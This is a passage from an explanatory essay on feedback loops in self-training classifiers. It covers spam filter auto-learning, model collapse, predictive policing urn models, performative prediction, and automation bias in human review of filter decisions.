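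| Message | Header | Body | Bayesian | Total | Total for learning | Label learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pharmacy advertisement | 6 | 8 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 14 | Spam |
| Club newsletter | 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 9 | None |
| Complaint that quotes a spam message | 1 | 12 | 0 | 13 | 13 | None |
| New scam that no test recognises | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Good |

Leaving out the Bayesian points weakens the loop the most. The newsletter reaches 12.5 only because the classifier already gives it a high score, so without those points it doesn't become a spam example. The classifier's scores no longer affect its training labels, so its errors don't reinforce themselves as they did with the travel budget. But it still learns any errors in the hand-written tests. If those tests wrongly give most newsletters from small clubs more than 12 points, the classifier will learn to associate clubs with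 spam, and its points will then push other club mail over the spam threshold.

Requiring points from both the header and the body protects the complaint, which contains a lot of spam text but arrives from an ordinary address. One badly written test can't create a spam label by itself, however many points it carries. A legitimate company can still fail both kinds of test, for example by sending a pushy sale announcement through a bulk mailing service that spammers also use. Administrators can waive the requirement for tests they consider extremely safe.

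The two score limits keep doubtful mail out of the training data, but they also mean that the classifier learns mostly from easy cases. A message needs a lot of evidence against it to become a spam example, but it can become a good example just because no test matched. The new scam in the table scores zero, so SpamAssassin teaches the classifier that the scam's wording is typical of good mail. Spam of this kind reaches the inbox, where a user can correct the label by reporting it.

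A SpamAssassin setting, off by default, restricts auto-learning to messages on which the Bayesian classifier disagrees with the label. SpamAssassin's developers say that this may or may not improve later verdicts but usually works very well and prevents "unnecessary overlearning". It would have limited the damage in the travel-budget example. If a score of 0.99 counts as agreement, the filter would have stopped learning after 37 budget messages instead of 100, and the meeting question would have scored 0.79 and still arrived. But the budget messages would have stayed blocked, because the rule stops the training only once the classifier makes the same error as the label.

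For training by hand, SpamAssassin's developers tell users in their FAQ that more mail can only improve accuracy, as long as everything is accurately classified and "manually verified". Auto-learning drops that condition in exchange for many more examples.

According to the *Learning* page of its documentation, the mail server Stalwart doesn't learn from its classifier's output alone. If the classifier calls a message spam but the sender is in the recipient's address book, or the recipient has already written in the same conversation, Stalwart adds the message to the training data as good. For spam examples, it uses mail sent to spam traps (addresses that no real person uses) and mail from senders on at least two public block lists.

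Address books and sent mail give the filter evidence that a message in the spam folder was good, even if the user never opens the folder. One-sided feedback normally doesn't provide this evidence. But it covers only people the user already knows, so a first message from a new client gets no protection. It can also be wrong. If a criminal takes over a friend's account and sends a scam from it, the address book will override a correct spam verdict and Stalwart will learn the scam as good mail.

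Requiring two block lists to agree works well only if the lists make their mistakes independently. Suppose each list wrongly includes 1% of legitimate senders. If their mistakes are independent, both lists will include about 1 in 10,000 legitimate senders. If one list copies the other, both will include 1 in 100, so the second list prevents no mistakes.

### When errors stay bounded

These designs differ in how many labels come from outside the loop. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out how much that matters for any model retrained partly on its own labels. In their setup, a model starts with data labelled by people. Each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the model then trains again on everything. They track a bias, such as the share of mail labelled "spam", and assume that training never moves it more than δ from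 its value in the training data.

The bias then stays within

δ × (m + k) / m

of its value in human-labelled data, however many rounds there are. A short calculation shows why. Let D be the distance between the accumulated training data and the human-labelled truth in the long run. The model adds at most δ, so its own labels are at most D + δ away. The human labels are not off at all, and the model supplies only k of every m + k new examples. So D = (D + δ) × k/(m + k), which gives D = δ × k/m, and the model's distance is D + δ, the formula above.

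If people label half of the new examples, the original error can at most double, and if they label a fifth, it can grow fivefold. If they label only one message in 100, the limit for a filter that flags 1% more of the mail than its training data would justify is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. The calculation also assumes that the human-labelled examples are a fair sample of all cases, but the corrections that users send to a spam filter come mostly from the inbox.

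The size of δ depends on how the model handles uncertain cases. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset with photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors. Nothing in the photographs shows which is which. A classifier that always picks the likelier label labels them all nurses, and retraining on those labels makes the imbalance worse. A classifier that labels a random two thirds of them nurses preserves the proportion, although it gets only five ninths of the labels right instead of two thirds. A spam filter with a fixed threshold behaves like the first classifier. It could keep blocking by threshold but choose the label it records for training at random, with a probability set by its score. That would preserve any error already in the score, so about 93 of 100 budget messages would still go into the training data as spam.

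Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea on three tasks. For image recognition, they used a dataset in which half the pictures were dogs. They started with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 when it labelled half. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the training set grew tenfold. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have seen the model improve and missed the increase in bias.

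The results were much worse for photographs of everyday activities. In the categories studied, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time when it labelled 80% of the new pictures, and 95% when it labelled half. Having people label the other half therefore gave little protection when the model's initial error was this large. Categories dominated by men drifted towards more men.

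In the third task, a small language model completed sentences. When it searched for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, exceeding the formula's limit. With random sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Training the model until it had nearly memorised its data cut the search method's final average to 0.8 but made the model far worse at predicting new text.

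### Models trained on other models' output

A spam filter that trains itself still receives real messages from outside, and only the labels are its own. When a language model trains on text written by an earlier model, the examples themselves are also machine-made. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as model collapse. Each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous one's output, so rare things drop out first. If something makes up one in 1,000 examples and the next generation trains on 1,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all, and then no later generation can recover it.

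In one experiment, researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. This reduced its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, from 115 to 34. The model then wrote a replacement for the whole training set, the next generation learned from the replacement, and so on. Without any of the original text, later generations' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor.

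Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that most such studies discard the old data at every step, whereas in practice data accumulates. They trained series of small language models, with between 9 and 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Error kept rising when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data, including the original stories. To check that this wasn't just an effect of having more data, they also trained models on equally large sets of purely synthetic text. Performance still degraded, though more slowly.

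For a simple linear model, the difference can be calculated. If the error from the first round of fitting is one unit and new data replaces the old, every generation adds another unit, so the total after 100 generations is 100. If synthetic data accumulates alongside the original, generation i adds only about 1/i², and the total never exceeds 1.65. If the training set grows just as fast but contains only synthetic data, generation i adds 1/i, so the total is about 5.2 after 100 generations and keeps rising without limit. Limiting the total error therefore depends on both keeping the original data and letting the dataset grow.

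In a test with generated pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error still rose slowly with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation produced a worse final model than training on real data alone, because synthetic data came to dominate the mix. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes regularly adding new real data as the other main remedy. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* shows theoretically that, in simplified networks, generations of learners that train on generated data can settle on a stable and well-structured dataset, but this result has not yet been extended to the nonlinear networks in common use.

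Keeping a spam filter's original human labels would stop later errors from swamping them. It would help less with new kinds of mail. The calculations of Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that the truth stays the same from one generation to the next, but Taylor and colleagues wrote that the source and content of spam could change hourly during a dedicated campaign. Messages that people sorted five years ago include no examples of this month's scams or of mail from a business that opened last week, so a self-training filter has only its own labels for those.

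## How a filter's decisions change the cases it sees next

A spam filter's decisions affect later cases in two ways, which have different remedies. Spammers reword their messages in response to what the filter blocks, and its operator looks for errors in places that depend on what it has caught before. More generally, a classifier's decisions can change the cases themselves by leading people to act differently. They can also influence where people gather evidence, even when the cases themselves stay the same.

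The clearest work on gathering evidence concerns police patrols. Police sent mostly to places with a lot of recorded crime tend to find most of the new crime there. An email provider would have the same problem if its paid reviewers mostly checked senders already known to send a lot of spam, because they would find most of the new spam from those senders too.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

PredPol, an American company, sold software that predicts where in a city police will record crime the next day. It borrowed its model from research on earthquakes, which tend to set off aftershocks nearby. In the model, each small area has a steady background rate of crime, and every recorded crime adds an increase that fades over time. According to an explanation cited in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the model suits earthquakes better because seismographs are everywhere and register every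 earthquake, whereas police officers find crime only where they go.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested the method on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a synthetic population matching the city's demography with a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, and the number of users varied mainly with population density. But two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

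Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups. The algorithm was only reproducing a pattern already in the records, so this result doesn't involve a loop. To study the loop, they assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted areas then rose further and further above those for other areas.

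The 20% figure is an assumption, and the drug-use estimates apply a national survey to a single city. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can happen, but gives little idea of how strong it would be in a real police force.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine a police force with one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, the force does the following:

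1. It draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is therefore both the police force's estimate of A's share of crime and the probability that A gets the next patrol.

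Suppose the districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first recorded crime is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from A, the urn has two red balls and one black one, so the next recorded crime has a 2/3 chance of coming from A as well. After two recorded crimes, the probability of three red balls and one black is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The reverse has the same probability, as does an even split. Every possible split remains equally likely however many crimes the force records. A's share of patrols eventually settles, and is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a one in five chance that one of two identical districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

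In general, the long-run share follows a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. If it starts with 600 red balls for A and 400 black, A's share will very probably stay between 57% and 63% indefinitely. With 60% of the balls, A gets about 60% of the patrols and so about 60% of the new records, and nothing moves the estimate towards the true figure of 50%.

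If the crime rates differ even slightly, the estimate moves too far. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. B's true share of crime is then 11/21, or 52.4%.

| B's share of existing records | B's share of new records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

B's share of new records is always higher than its share of existing ones, so its share of the total keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets every patrol.

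With rates this close, B's share of the records approaches 100% very slowly. The number of records in B grows roughly as the number in A raised to the power 1.1. If both start with 10, B's share is about 61% when A has 1,000 records and 76% when A has a million. B's share grows faster if the system trains only on recent records, as PredPol does, because new records then make up more of the total.

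Ensign and colleagues simulated forgetting by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They took the two parts of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents, and used Lum and Isaac's data to estimate that 3.69 and 2.82 incidents actually occurred there each day. If patrols were proportional to crime, the first area would get 56.7% of them. Within 1,000 simulated days it was getting all of them. They report similar results without forgetting.

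### Discarding records to correct the loop

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by changing only the third step. When the officer finds a crime, the force draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour.

Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, but A has 90% of the balls. Over 1,000 days, the officer spends about 900 in A and finds 90 crimes, and spends 100 in B and finds 10. The force records a crime in A only if a second ball is black, which has a 10% chance, so it records 9 of the 90. It records a crime in B only if the second ball is red, which has a 90% chance, so it records 9 of the 10. The new records are evenly split, which moves A's share of the balls towards 50%.

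The same cancellation works at any point. If A's share of the balls is x, the probability of adding a ball on a given day is

x × (A's crime rate) × (1 − x) for red, and

(1 − x) × (B's crime rate) × x for black.

Both contain the factor x × (1 − x), so new red and black balls arrive in proportion to the crime rates, whatever the urn contains. In the example, however, the force discards 82 of the 100 crimes. By the same principle, it could keep them all and give each one less weight where patrols are more frequent.

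This correction only requires changing the data that the prediction software receives, not the software itself. Ensign and colleagues tested it with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each, in which the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of data. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely between runs and didn't settle on the right ratio. With it, they were still noisy but varied around the right ratio.

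In these simulations, the force chose between the districts at random, with odds set by the predictions. If it had always patrolled the district with the higher prediction, it would have had no finds from the other to keep or discard. A spam filter with a fixed threshold has the same problem with the mail it blocks. The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in districts where they expect more crime, discarding records will not remove the resulting error.

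### Crimes that residents report

PredPol's main objection to the Oakland study was that its software isn't used to predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, as the company told Mic according to *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data was a version of the police department's crime reports, and that the study had simplified its description of the data for general readers.

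The objections are still important, because residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene.

Ensign and colleagues extended the urn to include such reports, which add balls of both colours every day wherever the officer goes. They concluded that reports weaken the loop but can't remove it. Their equation also gives the size of the remaining effect. The table applies it to their two Oakland districts, where the correct share is 56.7%, assuming residents report crime at its true rate.

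| Weight given to crimes that officers find | Long-run share of patrols in the busier district |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 6% | 56.9% |
| 0% | 56.7% |

On these figures, the loop is a serious problem for drug offences, which few people report, and a negligible one for a crime like burglary. That is a better defence of PredPol than the urn model might suggest, but when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's algorithm itself, it seemed susceptible to the loop even with many reported incidents.

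Residents don't report every crime, either. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that people are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. If residents of one district always report half as large a share of crimes as residents of another, the police will underestimate crime there, but the error won't grow. This creates a feedback loop only if patrols change how much people report. Heavy policing might lower the estimate by reducing trust and therefore reports, or raise it by making it easier to find an officer to report to.

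### Evidence from real patrols

Little of this evidence comes from police forces using the software. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study showed what the algorithm would have predicted and did not examine predictions that police had received. It also describes a study, published two years later, in which PredPol's founders used data from Los Angeles and found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol.

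This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts. It doesn't show that either was right, because analysts often work from the same records, as Lum and Isaac point out. Both could be sending too many patrols to the same neighbourhoods.

More recent work still relies on simulated policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore to compare several systems. Its maps show patrols more concentrated in certain neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day, which fits the urn model. Some concentration would be right if crime is concentrated too, so the maps alone can't show how much of the change was an error.

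Patrols may also prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. If they do, the district with more patrols will have less crime to find, and its recorded crime may fall instead of rising. The force can't tell from its records alone whether a district has few recorded crimes because patrols deter them or because nobody is there to see them. Deterrence belongs with the other mechanism, in which people respond to the classifier's decisions.

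### How senders respond to a filter

Taylor and colleagues compare a concentrated spam campaign to a game in which the spammer and the email provider take turns. Authentication lets a provider check that a message comes from the domain it claims. After it spread, spammers made one of the slower moves in this game and began sending from free email services, whose mail passes the check and comes from a reputable domain. They used programs to create thousands of accounts, and got people to solve the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Some of these people were paid, and others may not have known what they were helping with.

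Ordinary businesses adapt to filters too. In a 2012 post, *Gaming the Google mail filter and the modeling feedback loop*, the blogger mathbabe describes using Gmail's automatic form to filter out mailing lists she had joined by shopping online. More and more of these messages got through anyway. She assumed marketers had learned to avoid the filter but didn't know how, and one person's mailbox can't rule out other explanations. Filtering by product name worked better, but it would also have deleted a friend's message about the product.

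Her account of the incentive is convincing even if the cause is uncertain. If everybody uses the same filter, the only marketer to get past it has a great advantage over the rest. She contrasts this with the post office's address-reading machines, which don't lead people to write less clearly.

These responses can make a filter worse even if every label is correct. In the naive Bayes filter described earlier, "meeting" was eight times as common in good mail as in spam. Suppose spammers notice and start using it as often as honest senders do. The word then no longer affects the score, and the spam score of the note "Are you free for a meeting?" rises from 0.385 to 0.833. Suppose honest senders, worried about the filter, also use the word "free" half as often. It then appears in 15 good messages instead of 30, which doubles its odds of spam to 10 to 1. The note now scores 0.909 and goes to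 the spam folder.

When a spam filter treats a word as a sign of spam, each honest sender who avoids the word makes it stronger evidence against those who keep using it. Checking a random sample of blocked mail would reveal legitimate messages the filter had blocked, but it wouldn't stop honest senders or spammers from changing their wording again.

### Stable and optimal classifiers

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative sentence performs an action instead of describing one, as when somebody says "I promise".

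In ordinary machine learning, the data comes from a fixed source, and the goal is to find the classifier with the lowest average error on it. In performative prediction, each classifier θ produces its own data, D(θ), once an operator deploys it. A classifier can therefore be good in two different senses.

- A stable classifier has the lowest error of any classifier on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on that data returns the same classifier.
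- An optimal classifier has the lowest error when every classifier is measured on its own data.

A self-fulfilling prediction shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a bank serves two equally large groups of borrowers, whose default rates follow the formulas in Perdomo and colleagues' biased-coin example. In the riskier group, 70% would default if the bank's forecast had no effect. But a high forecast means a high interest rate, so every percentage point above 50% in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the default rate. In the safer group, 30% would default if the forecast had no effect, and every point below 50% in the forecast lowers the default rate by a quarter of a point.

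| Classifier | Forecast for the riskier group | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If the bank starts with 70% and retrains, its next forecasts are 75%, 76.25% and 76.56%, and they approach 76.7%, where the forecast is exactly right. The optimal classifier is wrong by ten points, but its average error is lower because it causes more of the riskier group to default and more of the safer group to repay, and outcomes close to 0% or 100% are easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the bank's prediction error, and the riskier borrowers would be better off with either of the other classifiers.

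Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal classifiers are close together when the response to the classifier is weak enough, but otherwise they can be very different. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable classifier has the highest error of any available, when each is measured on the data that results from its own use. An operator who retrains until nothing changes can therefore end up with the worst one.

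### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when retraining reaches a stable classifier at all. Their condition is

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data moves when the classifier changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the classifier moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a change in the data or the classifier can alter the slope of the error. Each round of retraining changes the classifier by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous round did. If that ratio is below one, the changes shrink towards zero.

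For estimating a single number by squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε only has to be below one. For example, a filter might estimate what share of messages containing "invoice attached" are spam. It starts at 0.9, and after each round it replaces its estimate with the share it observed in that round.

Suppose spammers respond gradually, so that the true share of spam among messages containing the phrase is 0.9 − 0.5 × the filter's estimate. The sensitivity ε is then 0.5. Suppose instead that they respond to the filter's threshold of 0.5. They stop using the phrase whenever the estimate reaches 0.5, so only good mail contains it. When the estimate is lower, they use the phrase so much that nearly all mail containing it is spam.

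| Round of retraining | Estimate with gradual response | Estimate with response to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 1 |
| Long run | 0.60 | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

With the gradual response, the changes halve each time. The threshold response, which follows an example by Perdomo and colleagues, has no stable estimate. Holding the estimate at exactly 0.5, which keeps the spammers away, gives the lowest error. The filter would then block every good message with an attached invoice, but the error formula doesn't include those mistakes.

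This example is closer to a real spam filter. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such sudden jumps are common when people make decisions by applying a threshold to a prediction, and that most earlier convergence results assume they don't occur. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes a different part of the theory, showing that retraining can converge for more complicated models if the data responds to them in a suitable way.

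Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on records of 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset. They assumed that applicants could adjust three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer to a lender. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted only slightly, and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. Only the smallest response they tried met the condition that guarantees retraining will settle, so the condition can be stricter than necessary.

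The dataset described real people, but their responses were simulated, which is still typical. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) know of no work that has put a series of models into use and recorded how the data changed after each. Such an experiment would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and its results would apply only to the models tested. So there is good mathematical evidence that retraining can settle or fail to settle, but almost no evidence about which happens in a given industry.

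Real data also changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. A spam filter receives more mail about parcels before Christmas, whatever it blocks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a hospital, where an ageing population changes the mix of patients and a system that predicts which of them need urgent care may change it too. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), Lee and Zrnic extend the theory to cover both kinds of change at once. Which classifier is stable then changes over time, and they analyse when repeated retraining can keep up.

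### Paying to get past a threshold

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which people know how the classifier works and change their features to get a better result. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave it its name in a 2016 paper. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the usual version, in which each person picks the new features that maximise

(benefit from the classifier's decision) − (cost of changing the features)

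A loan applicant might find it easy to raise their income a little, very hard to raise it a lot, and impossible to change their date of birth. The applicant's true label stays the same after such a change, but a marketer who stops emailing people who never subscribed really has improved the mail.

Suppose a spammer gains 10 units from delivering a "free money" message that scores 0.990. Each added word like "meeting" makes the message less persuasive and reduces that gain by 4 units. With a threshold of 0.9, the spammer needs two such words, which bring the score down to 0.61 and leave a gain of 2 units. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.6, the spammer needs three words, which would take away 12 units, more than delivery is worth, so the spammer gives up.

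The operator can therefore stop the spammer by choosing a threshold that anticipates the spammer's response, instead of retraining after each change. But an honest message whose only telling word is "free" scores 0.833. It used to arrive normally, and now its sender has to reword it or it will be filtered out. Honest senders bear part of the burden of keeping spammers out, and an evaluation of how the filter classifies only the mail that arrives will not measure that burden.

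The calculation also assumes that the spammer knows the scores, but most people see only a classifier's decisions. To keep the scores hidden, Taylor and colleagues decided against showing them in message headers, although showing them would have helped people who read their Gmail in other programs. A spammer with a test account can still learn a lot by sending many versions of a message and seeing which arrive.

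### Why fast responses favour automatic retraining

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that drivers adjust to a navigation system's advice within hours, but that loan applicants may take years to learn how a lender's model works. A lender may also have to wait years to find out whether new applicants will repay, so it has time to have people examine its decisions.

A spam campaign can change too quickly for a person to review each filter update. Suppose a campaign sends 100,000 messages an hour and rewords them every hour. If the filter needs 15 minutes of users' reports before it can retrain automatically, about 25,000 copies of each version get through. If a reviewer has to approve each update and takes two hours, all 100,000 get through, because the spammer has already reworded the message when the update arrives. Taylor and colleagues concluded that effective methods have to learn continuously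 and adapt to relatively few examples.

Automatic retraining limits the damage from each version of the filter, but it doesn't stop the spammer from adapting. In the invoice example, retraining more often would only make the estimate alternate faster. Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as a natural way for a classifier and its surroundings to reach a balance, but this depends on the surroundings changing only to a limited degree in response to each version. A spammer who can test every version within minutes is unlikely to respond in such a limited way.

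A filter that learns from a few examples makes mistakes more easily. If ten reports are enough to block a new message, a newsletter with 100,000 subscribers can be blocked when just one in 10,000 of them presses "report spam" by mistake or to unsubscribe. People can also deliberately corrupt a filter's training data by supplying misleading mail or false reports, and this is less likely to be noticed if the system retrains without review.

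The case for removing human reviewers is strong for phishing campaigns, which can change their wording every hour, but weak for most other mail. Somebody would have time to check the filter's decision on a newsletter or a new client's first message. However, a filter that retrains automatically to keep up with the fastest spammers normally applies the same updates to all the mail it receives.

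## Why people check a filter less and agree with it more

Even when people have time to check a filter's decisions, they check less as it improves, and those who do check often accept the filter's decision. They trust the filter over their own judgement, they become less attentive and get out of practice when its errors are rare, and managers cut the budget for checks that seem to find little. All of this can happen without any change to the filter.

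### Agreeing with the verdict

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong automated advice, like a reviewer who confirms a "probable spam" label on a colleague's message about the travel budget. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, like a user who pays a fraudulent invoice because it reached the inbox.

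Much of the evidence comes from aviation. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only reduce its power to idle. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually.

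The size of the effect varies a lot. Two aviation studies found more errors of commission than of omission, while another found omissions in 55% of cases and no errors of commission, so no single aviation figure will carry over to email. Remedies have had mixed results. In one study, making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. In another, two-person teams noticed no more of the problems that the automated device had missed than people working alone.

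Some deference to a filter is reasonable. Suppose a filter misclassifies 2% of messages and a reviewer, judging alone, misclassifies 3%, roughly the rate for Hotmail users sorting their own mail. If their mistakes are independent, in 10,000 messages the reviewer will correctly overrule the filter 194 times and wrongly overrule it 294 times. The filter is right in 60% of their disagreements, so a reviewer with no special information about a message would do better to accept its classification.

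*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people may accept an AI's recommendation by default if the AI has proved reliable, as long as somebody remains ready to override it when there is evidence that it has made a mistake or is working outside its field. But automation bias makes people overlook or discount exactly this evidence, as when the pilots didn't follow their sensible plan for handling the alert.

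### Absorbing a machine's bias

People can also carry a machine's errors over into their own judgement. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified biases and people who interacted with those systems became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly stronger than when people influenced one another, and participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

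Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. According to The Debrief, participants were less likely to be influenced when the researchers told them the judgements came from another person. The researchers think people have come to expect AI to be more accurate than humans.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors of judgement grow into much larger ones. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen to a spam filter. Suppose exactly half of a set of borderline messages are spam, but reviewers lean towards caution and call 52% of them spam. A filter trained on their labels triples the lean and calls 56% spam. The reviewers then see the filter's classifications and shift their own judgements halfway towards them, and the operator retrains the filter on their new labels.

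| Round | Reviewers call spam | Filter trained on their labels calls spam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 56% |
| 2 | 54% | 62% |
| 3 | 58% | 74% |
| 4 | 66% | 98% |

The reviewers' lean doubles each round. It would grow more slowly if they moved only a little towards the filter, but it would still grow as long as the filter exaggerated it. If the filter instead had half the reviewers' lean, the same process would bring them closer to the truth, from 52% to 51.5% and then 51.1%. This fits another of the team's findings, that interacting with accurate AI can improve people's judgement.

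The bias also weakens a protection described earlier. Under Taori and Hashimoto's limit, a self-training model's original error can at most double if people supply half of its new labels. If those people see the model's verdicts first and copy them in 60% of cases, only a fifth of all the new labels are independent of the model, and the limit rises to five times the original error. The operator would still record half of the labels as supplied by people.

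### When silence counts as agreement

Many filters don't require the user to agree with a label. *Feedback loop for spam prevention* (Rounthwaite, Goodman and colleagues, 2007), a patent granted to Microsoft, describes a "user-correction" method in which the existing filter labels all of a user's mail. Each label stands unless the user overrides it, for example by choosing "not junk".

Rounthwaite and colleagues consider this method better than asking users to label everything by hand. Many users dislike the work, and some forget that they joined a mailing list and mark its messages as junk, so the filter blocks legitimate mail indefinitely. They also prefer it to learning only from signs such as replies and forwarded messages, which gives a biased picture of the user's mail. But they still find it deficient, and their patent is for an alternative in which selected users vote on a sample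 of incoming mail that can include messages the filter would have blocked.

User correction is a weak check on a filter because a user's silence doesn't show that they agreed with it, or even saw the message. Automation bias makes silence even harder to interpret, because the user may have looked at a good message marked as spam and believed the filter.

Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 messages, 50 of them legitimate, and users look at a tenth of the spam folder. They see five of the legitimate messages. They rescue two, believe the filter about two others, and don't bother to rescue the last. If the operator treats every message they didn't rescue as spam, the filter gains 998 new examples of spam, 48 of them wrong, and its precision appears to be 99.8% when it is really 95%.

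If users looked through the whole folder with the same care, they would rescue 20 messages and the apparent precision would fall to 98%. The filter therefore appears more precise when its users pay less attention. An operator who rewards engineers for a low correction rate could encourage them to make the spam folder harder to find.

### Losing attention

Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones because reviewers have little reason to expect them. If 10% of blocked messages are good, a reviewer who reads 200 a day will see about 20 good ones. If the filter improves until only one in 5,000 is good, the same reviewer will see one about every 25 working days, and on all the other days "spam" will be the right answer for every message. Psychologists call the growing trust that follows a long run of correct automated verdicts "learned carelessness".

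Both experts and beginners become complacent, and practice does not reduce the effect. Complacency falls sharply when a system's reliability varies over time. A filter's operator can't make the filter worse on some days to keep reviewers alert, but could mix in test messages whose correct classification is already known.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which discusses AI agents that pass tasks to one another, warns that people who are asked too often to verify steps may start approving them by habit. It suggests making approval take a little more thought. It also warns against including a person who has no real control over the outcome and is there only to take the blame.

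### Losing practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how operators lose the skills they need to supervise a machine. Designers automate a task partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators lose the skill to take over when they don't use it. They also need more skill than when they worked by hand, because the machine is most likely to fail in unusual conditions.

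Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated system can rely on what they learned from doing the job by hand, but their successors lack that experience. For instance, staff who sorted a company's mail for years know what its customers' odd but genuine messages look like, while a reviewer hired after the filter was installed may know only the messages it flagged.

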